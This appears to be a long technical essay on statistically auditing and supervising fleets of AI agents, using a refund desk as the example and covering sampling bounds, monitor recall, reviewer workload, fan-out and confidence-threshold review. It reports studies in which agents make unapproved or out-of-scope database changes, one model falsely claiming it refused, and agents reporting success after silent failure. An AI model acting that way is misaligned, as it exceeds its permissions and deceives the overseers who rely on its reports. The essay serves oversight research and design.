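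Researchers have started applying the zero-failure formula to AI. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses it for repeated runs of AI research agents, where 90 runs without the event in question support a rate below 5% at 99% confidence. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use it to calculate how many audits are needed when independent experts question the people responsible for AI-written research to see whether they understand it. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

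Bodkin and colleagues address the way of working that a refund desk would adopt. They quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a stage at which hundreds to thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". They allow auditors to pick most projects by judgement, including by warning signs, but want some chosen at random so that trends are meaningful. Auditors can't skip a randomly chosen project. A refund desk needs that rule too, because the cases an auditor would most like to skip are the long and confusing ones.

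### Accepting or rejecting a day's work

A factory that buys ten thousand bolts can test a sample and send the whole batch back if too many are bad. This is acceptance sampling. A plan consists of a sample size *n* and a number *c*, the most failures the buyer will tolerate in the sample. The chance of accepting a large batch with failure rate *p* is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to c

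where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The graph of this chance against the failure rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Shewhart developed these curves and Dodge and Romig refined them, according to *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025), which applies them to building materials. They show the risks to both sides: the supplier may have a good batch rejected, and the customer may accept a bad one.

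For a refund desk, the batch could be one day's unflagged cases. If the sample fails, the supervisor reads the rest or stops the agents until somebody finds the cause. Here are two possible plans.

| True rate of wrong refunds | Accept if 60 audits find none | Accept if 181 audits find four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

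Both plans reject a batch 95% of the time when 5% of its refunds are wrong. The first plan tolerates no failures, so it would also reject nearly half of all days on which only 1% of refunds were wrong. A supervisor who had to read a whole day's cases that often would soon start ignoring the rule. The larger sample requires 121 more audits a day, but its rejections are better evidence of a high error rate.

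Acceptance sampling suits work that the shop can hold back as a batch, such as payments that go out overnight. It is less useful for refunds that reach the customer within seconds, because by the time a sample fails, the shop can only repair the mistakes.

### Sampling more where more is at stake

A purely random sample of refunds will consist mostly of small ones. The shop may prefer to audit more of the large ones, and it can do so without spoiling the estimate if it records each case's chance of selection. A failure that had a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 failures like it. The estimated total is therefore

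estimated failures = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the failures found

where πᵢ is the chance that the script would select case *i*. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Refund | Unflagged cases | Chance of audit | Audits | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 1 | 50 |
| $50 to $500 | 900 | 20% | 180 | 9 | 45 |
| Over $500 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
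| Total | 10,000 | | 460 | 15 | 100 |

Dividing 15 by 460 would give a failure rate of 3.3%, more than three times the weighted estimate of 1%. But half of the weighted estimate comes from a single failure among the small refunds, so finding a second one there would have raised the estimated total from 100 failures to 150.

An automatic judge can reduce this kind of noise. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, start from a prediction *m* of each run's chance of success, based on a judge's verdict and features of the run, and use random human audits to correct it. The estimated success rate is the average over all runs of

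m + (R/φ) × (Y − m)

where *R* is 1 if a person audited the run and 0 if not, φ is the chance of an audit, and *Y* is 1 if the audited run had succeeded. Suppose the prediction is 0.95 and the chance of an audit is 10%. A run without an audit counts as 0.95. An audited run counts as 1.45 if it succeeded and −8.55 if it failed. These values are absurd for a single run, but if the real success rate of such runs is 0.90, they average out to 0.90. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the audit probabilities are right.

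Measuring a judge's error rates once is not a reliable way to correct every later score, because the errors depend on what the judge reads. Ameur and colleagues tried this correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. In an earlier analysis of web agents that Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest runs and only 18 to 48% among the longest. A new agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is.

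Ameur and colleagues also calculate that, for estimating an overall failure rate, the chance of auditing a run should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is its expected failure rate, with a minimum so that no run is exempt. A group of cases with an expected failure rate of 10% would get about three times as many audits per case as one with 1%. In their simulations, auditing everything at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% above the best possible, so a desk that only wants to know its failure rate can use a plain random sample. The better reason to stratify is that some failures are much more serious than others.

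### Looking at results as they come in

Audit results arrive a few at a time, and a supervisor will naturally check them every day. Repeated checks make the usual confidence intervals unreliable, because those intervals assume a single look at the end. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of runs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams.

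Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. In a simple one, the supervisor keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose a failure rate of 0.5% is tolerable and 2% is not. A failure is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, so each failure multiplies the score by 4. Each clean audit multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. If the true rate is 0.5% or lower, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The supervisor can therefore check the score after every audit and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. Three failures within the first 79 audits are enough to reach that threshold.

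A long good record makes this test slow. After 300 clean audits the score has fallen to about 0.01, so it would take six failures in quick succession to reach 20. Agents can go wrong suddenly, such as when a returns policy changes, so a fleet needs a test that allows for a change at any point. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes one for companies that release new versions of a system based on offline tests. It checks a small random share of releases in full and feeds the results into an alarm with a fixed lifetime limit on false alarms. The guarantee holds for any share above zero, and a larger share mainly makes the alarm faster. In simulation, the alarm went off falsely in 2.5% of runs, within its 5% limit, although the paper notes that a fully valid version would also have to account for uncertainty in its parameters.

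Ameur and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold at every look simultaneously. The intervals contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of their simulated streams, but they were wider. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the idea by starting with a fixed audit rate and then adjusting it according to the labels collected so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends it to auditors who decide as they go which weaknesses to probe and when to stop. A pass applies only to that particular search, so a supervisor can't read the result as a failure rate for ordinary work.

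### How financial auditors do it

Financial auditors also have to judge many transactions from a few, and their rules under *AS 2315* are close to the statistics above. In one example, an auditor who will tolerate a 5% deviation rate checks 60 items. The risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low if the auditor finds no deviations, but unacceptably high if there are two or more. This is consistent with the zero-failure formula, which gives a 4.6% chance of 60 clean items at a 5% rate. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, for which the exact upper limit would be 7.7%.

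Auditors examine in full any item for which they think sampling risk is unjustified, such as one whose misstatement could alone exceed the tolerable amount, and sample from the rest. They may divide the rest into groups of similar items, and they project the errors in each group's sample onto that group. When testing a control, they ordinarily count a selected item as a deviation if they can't check it, for instance because the paperwork is missing. They also look for the cause of each error, because a misunderstood instruction has different implications from carelessness, and evidence of fraud calls for a wider inquiry. At a refund desk, a wrong payment caused by a misread policy is a reason to search for every other refund made under that policy.

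The PCAOB also describes how other safeguards can shrink the sample:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

*AR* is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a serious misstatement. *IR* is the risk that one arises at all, *CR* the risk that the company's controls miss it, and *AP* the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it. *TD* is the acceptable risk that the sample misses it. If *AR* is 5%, *IR* is at its maximum of 1, *CR* is 50% and *AP* is 30%, then *TD* is 33%. Using this *TD* in the zero-failure formula, with a tolerable rate of 5%, would cut the sample from 59 cases to 22.

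A refund desk could put its monitor and its verifier into the same formula, but it would first need their miss rates, which it learns from the audit. Multiplying the risks also assumes that the two safeguards miss different errors, which is false if both misread the returns policy. A new desk should set both risks to 100% and take the full sample.

Accounting rules let auditors select items haphazardly, without a formal random method, partly because statistical sampling costs money for training and design. Supervising a fleet of agents calls for a stricter rule, and a script can draw a random sample at almost no cost when every case is already in a database.

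### What weakens the bound

**Audits taken in groups.** Suppose the supervisor saves effort by choosing 30 products at random and auditing ten refunds for each. Refunds for one product often fall under the same policy clause, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the outcomes in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* audits per group, the sample is worth fewer independent audits by a factor called the design effect:

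design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten audits per group and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 audits therefore give about as much information as 300 / 3.7, or 81, independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors rises from 1% to 3.6%.

Agent runs on the same task can be strongly correlated. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured correlations of 0.25 to 0.81 between attempts at the same task in six of seven collections; the seventh had only 21 runs. In one collection, 1,280 customer-service runs gave only as much information as 257 independent ones. In another, 520 runs on 13 command-line tasks gave as much as 30. The researchers also tested a method that decides how many runs an automatic judge may handle without a person, assuming the runs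 are independent. On a set of browser tasks, the method assigned 98% of the runs to the judge. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the judge's error rate exceeded the agreed limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to 5%.

Gan and colleagues solve this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. But their method doesn't help when an audit finds no failures, because every resample will also have none. The simpler remedy is to draw each case separately from the full set of cases, so that the sample represents the set fairly even if failures cluster. The sample still predicts next week's refunds less well, because one new cause can produce errors in hundreds of them at once.

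If a share p of refunds are wrong and an auditor recognises only 80% of those, the chance that an audit looks clean is 1 − 0.8p. The upper limit on the error rate must then be divided by 0.8, so 299 clean audits support a rate below 1.25% rather than 1%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 373 clean audits. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" claim to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The shop can measure its auditors' detection rate by planting errors for them to find.

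More audits won't catch failures that the auditor can't see. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the full database before and after each run, looking for irreversible changes outside the task. One task required approval from an advisory board before a change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval and then said it had refused. An auditor who read only the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The benchmark's own checks looked at a few fields related to the goal. Three other models did damage in 20 runs of this task, and the checks passed 18 of those runs because the damage was in other fields. An auditor of refunds should therefore look at everything the agent changed, including records unrelated to the payment.

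**Updates.** The bound describes the agents that did the audited work. Because false success varies so widely between models, the shop should restart its count of clean audits when it switches models. Ameur and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to a single frozen agent with independently drawn tasks. If the shop audits 20 unflagged cases a day and changes the model or its prompt every ten working days, it never gets past 200 clean audits per version, which support a limit of 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it must audit more cases a day or update less often. Some changes also come from outside, such as a new returns policy or a payment provider that alters its error messages.

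The supervisor may reasonably decide that correcting a typo in the prompt doesn't create a new version, but the old audits provide no evidence for that judgement.

No affordable audit sample can rule out very rare disasters. Suppose one refund in 100,000 empties a customer's account. At 400 cases an hour, this would happen about once every 250 hours. A sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including such a case, and supporting the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 clean audits. The shop has to prevent these failures directly, for example by capping the amount an agent can pay or requiring approval for every large refund.

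Khurdi's data also support this for tests before deployment. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and a single run of such a combination caused no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so an auditor would need about 18 runs of that task to bring the chance of missing the damage below 5%. Khurdi built the tasks to make damage fairly common, so real rates may be much lower, which would make testing even less likely to find it. Khurdi concludes that every run should be checked at the moment the agent commits a change.

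Counting failures can also hide their size. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 cases it had no reason to touch. In an audit report, that run and a single misdirected case would each count as one failure.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

If two detectors look for failures in the same work, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a monitor finds 40 wrong refunds and a separate ledger check finds 30, with 20 found by both, and a person has confirmed them all. The monitor caught 20 of the ledger check's 30, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all wrong refunds, its 40 are two thirds of the total:

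N ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten escaped.

The formula works only if the second detector is no more likely to catch a failure that the first caught than one that the first missed. Usually it is more likely, because both detectors find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there were 100 wrong refunds. Independent detectors that found 40 and 30 of them would share about 12, and the formula would give 100. If they share 20 because they tend to miss the same errors, the formula gives 60. The detectors found 50 between them, so the shop believes that ten failures escaped when 50 did.

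Language-model judges tend to err together. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which judges' errors remained strongly related even among runs with the same outcome and similar length. Two of those judges were built on the same model. They also show that two judges are generally not enough to estimate a success rate without human labels. Three can be enough, but only if their errors are independent. As they made three simulated judges more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With random human audits of 10% of runs, the average error stayed below 1 point. They recommend random audits as the default wherever there is a budget for human auditors, with a panel of judges as a supplementary check.

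A random audit can serve as the second detector. Suppose the supervisor audits a random 10% of all cases, flagged or not, and finds 30 wrong refunds, 20 of which the monitor had flagged. Because the cases are chosen at random, the audit doesn't favour failures that are easy for the monitor to detect. The monitor's recall is about two thirds, with a 95% Wilson interval of 49 to 81%. If the monitor caught 200 wrong refunds over the same period, there were about 300 in total, and it missed about 100. This estimate still leaves out any failure that the auditor would not recognise.

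## How the rate of silent failure sets the supervisor's workload

Random audits give the shop its rate of silent failure and its monitor's recall. With those and a few other rates, the shop can calculate how much work will reach the supervisor and how many wrong refunds will go undetected. One surprising result is that agents that fail a tenth as often do not let one person supervise ten times as many tasks.

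### The four sources of work

A supervisor who manages by exception opens a case for one of four reasons. The monitor has flagged a refund that is wrong, the monitor has flagged one that is fine, the agent has admitted failure, or the script has drawn the case for a random audit. For *N* tasks, the workload in minutes is

workload = N × (b × r × m₁ + s × f × m₂ + h × m₃ + u × a × m₄)

- *b* is the base rate of silent failure, and *r* is the share of silent failures that the monitor flags.
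- *s* is the share of tasks that are sound, and *f* is the false-alarm rate.
- *h* is the share of tasks that end in honest failure.
- *u* is the share of tasks that nobody has flagged or admitted, which is b(1 − r) + s(1 − f), and *a* is the chance that the script picks such a task for an audit.
- *m₁* to *m₄* are the minutes that a person needs for a true flag, a false alarm, an honest failure and an audit.

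Honest failures reach the supervisor whether or not the monitor flags them, so *r* covers only silent failures. For the monitor in the earlier example of 100 refunds, *r* is 50%, not the overall 60%.

The matching formula for escaped failures is

escaped failures = N × b × (1 − r) × (1 − a)

It assumes that anyone who opens a wrong case will notice the error, which is optimistic.

Here are both formulas applied to those 100 refunds, with an audit of 10% of the 74 unflagged cases. The minutes are invented. A true flag takes longest to handle because somebody has to repair the damage.

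| Reason for opening the case | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flag | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| False alarm | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Honest failure | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Random audit | 7.4 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 33.4 | | 178 |

The forty agents finish 100 refunds every 15 minutes, so 178 minutes of work per 100 refunds would keep twelve people busy. Reading every case would take twenty people, not counting repairs. The shop therefore saves eight salaries but misses about five wrong refunds per 100 processed (12 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 5.4).

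### A real detector on 1,000 runs

Advani reports how the word-counting classifier performs when a supervisor has time to read the top 5, 10 or 20% of runs. The test covered only sound runs and false successes, and about 7% were false successes. This table converts the results into counts per 1,000 runs.

| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False alarms | Precision | False successes missed |
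|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 72% | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 31% | 8 |

As the supervisor reviews more flags, each additional false success takes longer to catch. If a review takes ten minutes, going from 50 flags to 100 takes about 34 minutes of reading for each additional false success caught, and going from 100 to 200 takes about 84 minutes.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a new desk. They correspond to the easier version of Advani's test, in which runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83. If its scores for sound runs and for false successes follow bell curves of the same width, flagging 100 runs would catch about 32 of the 70 false successes and miss 38 instead of 20.

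Advani also claims that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge for the same amount of reading, but the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The judge's recall and precision imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes. In such a set, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could find only 22% of the false successes, and this one found 13%. On a set with 7% false successes, the judge's recall would be about 21% under the bell-curve assumption, compared with 46% for the classifier on unfamiliar tasks, so the classifier would find about twice as many.

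Besides the flagged runs, the supervisor must handle honest failures, where the agent admits it failed. The benchmark had 753 of these in 9,876 runs, or about 86 for every 1,000 runs of the kind in the table. At a 10% flag rate, the supervisor would open 186 cases per 1,000 runs, nearly half of them honest failures. A team staffed for the flag rate alone would be badly short of people. About 41 runs per 1,000 would also end with an ambiguous message, and the test did not measure how many of those the classifier would catch.

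Suppose a supervisor spends six hours of an eight-hour day on reviews, at ten minutes each. That allows 36 reviews. The number of tasks that one person can cover, or the supervisor's span, is then

span = reviews per day / share of tasks that need a review

At a 10% flag rate, the supervisor's span is 360 tasks a day, leaving out honest failures and audits. The forty refund agents finish that many in 54 minutes. Including honest failures reduces the span to about 210 tasks. These figures assume that the supervisor spends ten minutes on each case, and they would double if each case took five.

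### If agents fail a tenth as often

One could object that agents keep improving, so a shop only needs to wait until silent failures are rare. Suppose they become ten times rarer, falling from 7% of tasks to 0.7%, while the detector's error rates stay the same. At the middle setting in the table, its recall is 72% and its false-alarm rate is 50 in 930, or 5.4%. In 1,000 tasks there are now 7 false successes and 993 sound runs:

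true flags = 7 × 0.72 ≈ 5

false alarms = 993 × 0.054 ≈ 53

The supervisor gets 58 flags per 1,000 tasks instead of 100, and only 5 of them point to real failures. The span rises from 360 tasks to about 616, compared with the 3,600 that a tenfold gain would have given. Even agents that never failed would produce 54 flags per 1,000 tasks, so this detector limits the span to about 670 tasks.

Escaped failures do fall tenfold, from 20 per 1,000 tasks to 2, and for many organizations this benefit matters more than the span. The objection is correct about the harm from silent failures, but not about the work of looking for them.

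If honest failures also become ten times rarer, the span including them rises from 210 to about 540, because an agent that admits failure causes no false alarm.

A shop can benefit much more from better agents by moving the detector's threshold. This table gives the span and the escaped failures at each of the detector's three settings, again excluding honest failures and audits.

| Setting | Span at 7% | Escaped per 1,000 at 7% | Span at 0.7% | Escaped per 1,000 at 0.7% |
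|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (5% flagged at first) | 720 | 34 | 1,940 | 3.4 |
| Middle (10% flagged at first) | 360 | 20 | 616 | 2.0 |
| Loose (20% flagged at first) | 180 | 8 | 234 | 0.8 |

A shop that ran the middle setting with the old agents could switch to the strict one with the new agents. One person would then cover more than five times as many tasks, and the rate of escaped failures would fall to about a sixth. A shop that left the threshold alone would lose most of this gain. At the loose setting, better agents hardly reduce how much the supervisor has to read.

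The span of 1,940 is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a precision that Advani puts between 57 and 86% with 95% confidence. Over that range, the span could be from about 1,400 to 3,300. An organization would need to measure its own false-alarm rate, which is easy because every false alarm gets a review.

When failures are rare, the supervisor's workload depends almost entirely on the detector's false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 0.7%, halving the middle setting's false-alarm rate raises the span from 616 to about 1,130 and leaves escaped failures unchanged. Raising its recall from 72% to 90% cuts escaped failures from 2.0 to 0.7 per 1,000 but leaves the span almost unchanged, at about 600. With recall still at 72%, reaching a span of 3,600 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the present rate. A second check on flagged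 cases can bring false alarms down that far, as it did in Claude Code's auto mode, but there it also let more bad actions through.

The detector may also get worse as agents improve. The remaining failures could be subtler than the ones that disappeared, and their wording may change. When Advani trained the classifier on 2024 models and tested it on newer ones, using successive versions of the benchmark, the AUROC was only 0.73. Retraining also gets harder, because at a rate of 0.7% an organization would need to check about 14,000 cases to collect 100 false successes.

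When failures are rare enough, the monitor's flags are no longer worth reading. With failures at 7%, the supervisor reads two flagged cases for each real failure, which takes 20 minutes. At 0.7%, it takes nearly twelve cases, or almost two hours. Two hours is worth spending to stop a $5,000 payment to the wrong person, but not to stop a mistaken $20 refund. A company with very reliable agents could sensibly run the monitor only on large refunds and rely on random audits for the rest.

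### Fan-out, and why it overstates the span

For more than twenty years, robotics researchers have tried to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

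fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A refund agent that works for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help has a fan-out of 60 / 3, or 20. Some researchers prefer to call this help "interaction effort", since most of it is thinking and hard to time.

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in the direction it is given until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Anyone can time how long it runs before stopping. But they also warn that a robot can be closing in on its target at full speed while heading into a cul-de-sac. In their experiments, people frequently spotted problems like this and stepped in before the robot had detected anything, because they could see where it was going. A supervisor looking at a list of closed refunds can't watch the work in this way.

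Silent failures therefore inflate the measurement. Suppose the refund agent still goes wrong every 57 minutes on average, but half the time it reports success and carries on. Someone who times the gaps between its requests for help will measure an average of 114 minutes and calculate a fan-out of 39 instead of 20. The formula gives a higher fan-out even though the agent is no better at refunds and has become worse at reporting trouble.

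Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected part of this by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time includes both the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one and the time before the operator notices that anything is wrong. If trouble at the refund desk goes unnoticed for 12 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 20 to 57 / 15 + 1, or 4.8.

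They tested this on twelve people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. The missions kept changing, so the operators had to replan repeatedly. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by a problem the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds. In the busier missions, including both kinds of wait lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

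The 36% came from a version that Cummings and Mitchell call management by exception. The computer armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. This differs from a queue of flagged cases because the computer announced every action in advance. Even so, operators lost more than a third of their predicted capacity, mainly to problems they had overlooked. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

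One of the other versions highlighted periods when the operator would be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, stopped noticing what the drones were doing, and ended up with longer queues than operators who had less help. A dashboard with similar features could cause the same problem.

Those operators did eventually notice many of the problems. But if nobody flags, audits or complains about a false success, its waiting time never ends, so the corrected formula can't produce a useful number for it either. A refund desk should use the span formula, which counts escaped failures separately.

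Later work mostly agrees that fan-out is too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the standard version assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms, though handling them was most of the work in the example above. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. False completion reports could easily reduce actual fan-out further, since they give people a reason to trust an agent for longer than they should.

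*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, found in simulations that the largest team one person could handle was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and that the order in which the person served the robots made a difference. But that result is about scheduling help, and a schedule can include only the robots known to need it. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also criticises older models for assuming that a person deals with one robot at a time. This assumption seems especially dated for software agents, because a supervisor who corrects one misread policy may fix the work of all forty refund agents at once. For that kind of problem, the old formula could underestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

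Olsen and Goodrich also considered how to choose which robot to look at next. A fixed rotation is simple but slow to reach the robot that most needs help. A computed measure of need is faster if it is accurate, but can be worse than the rotation if it isn't. For example, a measure based on lack of progress will keep sending the person back to a robot with a broken wheel, and a security system that looks for movement will show the guard waving trees throughout a windstorm.

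A monitor's precision should be at least as high as the base rate of failure. If it is lower, the supervisor would find more failures by opening cases at random. Advani's classifier easily meets this standard even after the tenfold improvement in the agents, because 8.6% of its flags are correct, while only 0.7% of tasks are false successes.

### Queues

The span is an average, and flags don't arrive at even intervals. Some will arrive while the supervisor is busy with another case. If flags arrive at random, one person handles them in order and the length of a review varies widely (technically, it follows an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives the long-run average wait before a review begins:

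average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the utilisation, the share of the day that the supervisor spends on reviews. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. With ten-minute reviews and an eight-hour day, the waits are:

| Utilisation | Reviews per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 10 minutes |
| 75% | 36 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | about 43 | 90 minutes |
| 95% | about 46 | 190 minutes |

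The 36 reviews assumed above put the supervisor at 75% of capacity. Seven more flags a day would triple the average wait. A slightly more sensitive monitor or a few more agents could easily add that many, and the longer wait would be hard to predict from the daily total, since 43 reviews still fit into the day.

If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long. But the formula assumes that flags don't come in bursts, and at a refund desk they often do. A new returns policy that confuses all forty agents might produce 50 flags within an hour, which is more than a full day of reading.

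Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold would be about 34 reviews a day. The queueing formula suggests a similar limit for a different reason, so planning for people to be fully occupied is a mistake for both reasons.

### Choosing how much to review: the READY test

All of these calculations start from known error rates and work out how much the supervisor must read. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent usually knows how reliable the results must be instead, and wants to find the least review that will achieve that. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this in *READY or Not*. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI.

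The test used clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question about past care, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) and the time of the scan, then apply the medical definition to the later results. It answers yes or no, or reports that the data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous, and states its confidence as a percentage.

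Sixteen systems each worked on the same 750 cases. The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375 and used them in three steps.

1. On the first half, they compared each system's answers with the correct ones. They then looked for the confidence threshold that needed the least human review. The policy accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
2. They froze the threshold.
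3. On the other half, they tested whether the frozen policy met the target. An estimate above the target was not enough. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval had to reach it as well.

The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × p + (1 − c) × q

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *p* is the share of those that are correct, and *q* is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues had no human reviewers in the experiment. They assumed that *q* was 90% for every case.

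For their main comparison they chose two systems with nearly the same accuracy on the first half, and set a target of 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower limit of reliability | 79.7% | 82.6% |

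GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5 and was still less reliable. A company that compared only their accuracy would have considered the two systems equal. One person doing 36 ten-minute reviews a day could cover about 92 of GPT-5.4's cases or 122 of Sonnet 5's, but a clinical audit surely takes longer than ten minutes to check.

By the workload formula, most of the extra review work with GPT-5.4 came from false alarms, which are correct answers sent to review. If both halves were about equally hard, each system got just over 100 of the 375 test cases wrong. Sonnet 5's threshold sent roughly 60 of these wrong answers to review, along with about 50 correct ones. GPT-5.4's threshold sent about 52 wrong answers and about 95 correct ones.

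The researchers picked this pair because the two systems had matching accuracy but confidence scores of different quality, so the gap between them is an illustration, not a typical figure. Across all sixteen systems, however, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.12). A company therefore can't assume that the most accurate agent will need the least supervision.

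Fifteen of the sixteen systems officially met the target. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values and met the target only when every case was reviewed. The system that failed, GLM-5.2, had looked promising because it sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability on the test half was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%, below the target.

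GLM-5.2 failed even though the researchers had aimed five points above each target when they chose the thresholds. Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A threshold that met its target on past cases may therefore miss it next month, especially if it was set without a margin. This comparison is perhaps the most useful result in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the medical setting.

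The policy relies entirely on the agent's self-report, so it accepts wrong answers without review when the agent is confident in them. Sonnet 5's figures imply that about 43 of the 264 answers accepted without review were wrong, and GPT-5.4's imply about 50 of 228. These escaped failures make up 11% and 13% of all cases. READY accepts any score that ranks cases by risk, so the same procedure could use a signal that the agent doesn't write, but Chatrath and colleagues did not test one.

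The 76% target is also low. The best systems were right 75.7% of the time without review, so supervision had to add very little, and a hospital would be unlikely to accept one wrong audit in four. Higher targets quickly became impractical. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. This is partly because the five-point margin turns a target of 85% into 90%, which is exactly the accuracy the assumed reviewers would achieve if they handled every case.

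The result depends heavily on those assumed reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values and the same 76% target.

| Reviewed cases that end up correct | GPT-5.4, sent to review | Claude Sonnet 5, sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The difference between the two systems nearly disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 points with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, nine of the sixteen systems can meet the target only by sending every case to a person. The quality of the flags matters more when reviewers are weak, because each unnecessary review takes time and adds less reliability.

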